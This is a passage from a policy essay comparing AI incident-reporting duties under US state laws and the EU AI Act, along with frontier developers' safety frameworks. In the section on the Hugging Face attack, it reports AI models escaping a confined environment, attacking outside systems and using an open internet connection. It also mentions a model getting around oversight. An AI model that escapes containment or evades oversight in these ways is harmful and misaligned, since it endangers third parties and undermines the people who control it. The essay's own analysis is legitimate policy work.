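The EU penalty comes from RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, and the enforcement date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All three states also give developers 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

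Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period can start before a developer has decided whether an incident occurred, as soon as it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. Illinois uses the same test. Unlike a CVE numbering authority, a developer therefore gains little by postponing its decision.

### Small fines, and none for small developers

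A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The New York Law Journal calls the stakes "modest". The original New York bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The governor proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying from the tech industry, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025).

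The states' penalties for failing to report also apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model with its investors' money must report a critical safety incident, but these laws set no fine if it doesn't. Its duty therefore isn't binding in the sense used here. This gap may not matter much while training a frontier model is so expensive that few small companies try it.

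### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

The July attack by OpenAI's models is a useful test of the state laws because it was the kind of event that made people want reporting rules. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. The models got out of a confined environment, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that escaping isn't the same as deceiving the developer, or that the escape didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The opposite argument is also reasonable, but the developer is the first to decide whether it has anything to report.

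Anthropic's three incidents fit the definition even less well, because a model can use an internet connection left open by mistake without deceiving anyone.

An earlier version of New York's law would probably have required developers to report more incidents. The National Law Review lists the events that version covered, including the escape or theft of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The final law sets a short reporting deadline, but it replaced this list with California's four events.

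The EU's rules fit these attacks better, since a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody gets hurt. But the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer might argue that a model still in testing isn't covered. The state laws don't have this problem, since their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model.

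In the earlier hospital example, a developer learns on Thursday 7 January 2027 that its agent has copied a hospital's files. If that is all the agent did, the state laws probably require no report. If it also locked the hospital's records and the resulting delay in treatment injured a patient, New York and Illinois would require a report by Sunday 10 January, and California by 22 January. SAFE's draft would have members report by 13 January in either case.

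### Who hears about it

Other developers would learn very little from a report to a state. All three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2028 and 2029. A developer whose model has the same weakness might therefore wait a year for a brief account of it.

| What a developer knows | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
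|---|---|---|
| Its model has caused a death | Report to the state | Report to the AI Office |
| Thieves have copied its weights, with no injuries | Usually no report | Probably a report, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| How it protects its own weights | Large developers must publish a description | It must protect the model and its infrastructure adequately |
| A jailbreak also works on rivals' models | No duty to tell the rivals | No apparent duty to tell the rivals |
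| Its model has found a flaw in someone else's software | No duty to tell the maintainer | No apparent duty to tell the maintainer |

The coalitions deal with the last two rows, which the laws barely cover. The only European exception is an upcoming duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to tell maintainers about flaws in a product's components.

Section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols". The punctuation makes the phrase hard to read, but it seems to mean plans for sharing information after a critical safety incident. The office could perhaps require a developer to publish its plan for warning others, but it is less clear that it could require the developer to warn them.

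Developers may also worry about how regulators will use their reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but nobody knows yet whether this will hold in practice. The state laws keep reports from the public, but they don't appear to stop an attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it. The 2015 sharing act gives companies much stronger protection, at least for the information it covers.

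### Checking whether a company stayed silent

The states rely partly on employees to find out about incidents that a company hasn't reported. In California, a developer can't retaliate against staff responsible for managing incident risks who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer could use these protections to report a dangerous near miss that the company doesn't have to report.

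Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months. This is the closest the state laws come to requiring near-miss reports, since the assessment can cover a model that has been getting around oversight. But the summary gives the company's view of a risk and may leave out the individual episodes behind it.

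Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and not take copies. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

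The audit covers the Act's section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor therefore doesn't have to compare the company's reports with its logs, a check that SAFE also lacks. She might still find an unreported incident, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company has to follow it.

### How safety frameworks became law

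Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of a voluntary AI practice that has become law. A framework describes the dangerous abilities a developer looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* and promised to publish frameworks. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which made frameworks compulsory for large developers.

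California's legislature acknowledged that its requirement came from existing industry practice. It found that the major developers had voluntarily established frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough. New York's findings repeat this almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states require identical frameworks.

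Sixteen months is much shorter than the four to six years the British and American product codes took. It must have helped that the companies had already written most of the text. Anyone can also check whether a document is on a website, and a company can publish one without trusting its rivals, but sharing a jailbreak has none of these advantages.

California's law follows the outline of the Seoul promises. Large developers must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and secure unreleased weights. Unlike the promises, the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

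California's SB 53 omits the most demanding promise that companies made in Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The law also leaves the thresholds to the developer. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

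The signatories in Seoul had also promised to work towards sharing information and to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Neither promise became a duty in SB 53. The closest provision requires developers, when they release a model, to publish a way for people to contact them. Unlike the British rule for doorbell cameras, it doesn't require them to accept vulnerability reports through this channel or to say when they will answer.

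The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. This keeps more of the Seoul promise than California did, though the company still writes the criteria. The code's publication requirement is weaker than California's because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks when this is needed to reduce risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains.

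### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. No law had required the pause, so Anthropic could drop it without a penalty.

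SB 53 had been in effect for almost two months by then, but it wouldn't have prevented the change. A large developer can alter its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's policy counted as its framework under the law, California could only have required an explanation. The fine applies to companies that break their current promises, so a cautious company has a reason to make fewer.

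The same mechanism could give some legal force to a coalition's rules. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that it will report serious incidents to SAFE within four business days. If it misses the deadline, California's Attorney General could sue it for breaking its own framework, even though SAFE cannot fine anyone. But the developer would have to make this promise voluntarily, and could later remove it.

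Federal guidance could become binding in a similar way. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting is at least roughly as strict as their own rules, California and New York may accept compliance with it instead. Illinois must designate such a document if one meets the state's conditions, which include independent audits. A developer that chooses this route violates state law if it doesn't follow the federal document, even if the document is only advice. The national standards that Trump's AI task force discussed in November might eventually qualify.

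### What OpenAI wants compulsory, and what it offers

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Its help for people who defend software against AI-driven attacks has mostly been voluntary. It expanded a programme that gives security firms access to its models (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026) and offers defenders $1 billion in credits (OpenAI's *Daybreak* page).

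These offers may help a hospital or an overworked software maintainer more next year than a law would. But OpenAI chooses who receives them and can end the programme. Its disclosure policy isn't binding either, so a national safety law could satisfy OpenAI's request and still leave vulnerability sharing voluntary.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, but it has no legal force. The federal review of new models under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for setting no public criteria for the trusted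 partners who get early access.

The accord and the Illinois law both call for an outside auditor. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for skipping the audit, while skipping the accord's audit brings only criticism. California forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Ignoring the accord would not break that law, but falsely claiming to have followed it, or to have had the audit, might.

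The future of the state laws is uncertain. IAPP reports that a White House executive order tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws with a weaker national one, developers could have fewer duties than they do now.

### Do the big developers gain?

Critics of such rules argue that large developers want them because they already comply. A company with a published framework and a team of lawyers spends little more under SB 53, while a competitor without them has to spend more to comply. A single national law would also save the large company from filing separate paperwork in three states. The fines are small enough that the law's main effect may be to let the company tell customers it is regulated by the government.

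When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without a common requirement, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Five months later, Anthropic made its own promise to pause depend on what its competitors were doing, which is evidence for this argument.

The laws also spare small companies most of the work. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a short transparency report and file incident reports, and it isn't fined for failing to file them. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes. The critics' argument is therefore weak when applied to start-ups. It is stronger for a rival that is large enough to need a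 framework and hasn't written one, though it seems reasonable to ask a company with half a billion dollars in revenue to explain how it prevents catastrophes.

I think the better complaint is that large developers gain from how little the laws require. The states made developers publish what the leading companies were already publishing, but left out the promises to stop and to share. The industry's lobbying in New York fits this reading, because the resulting bill kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the fine by 90%.
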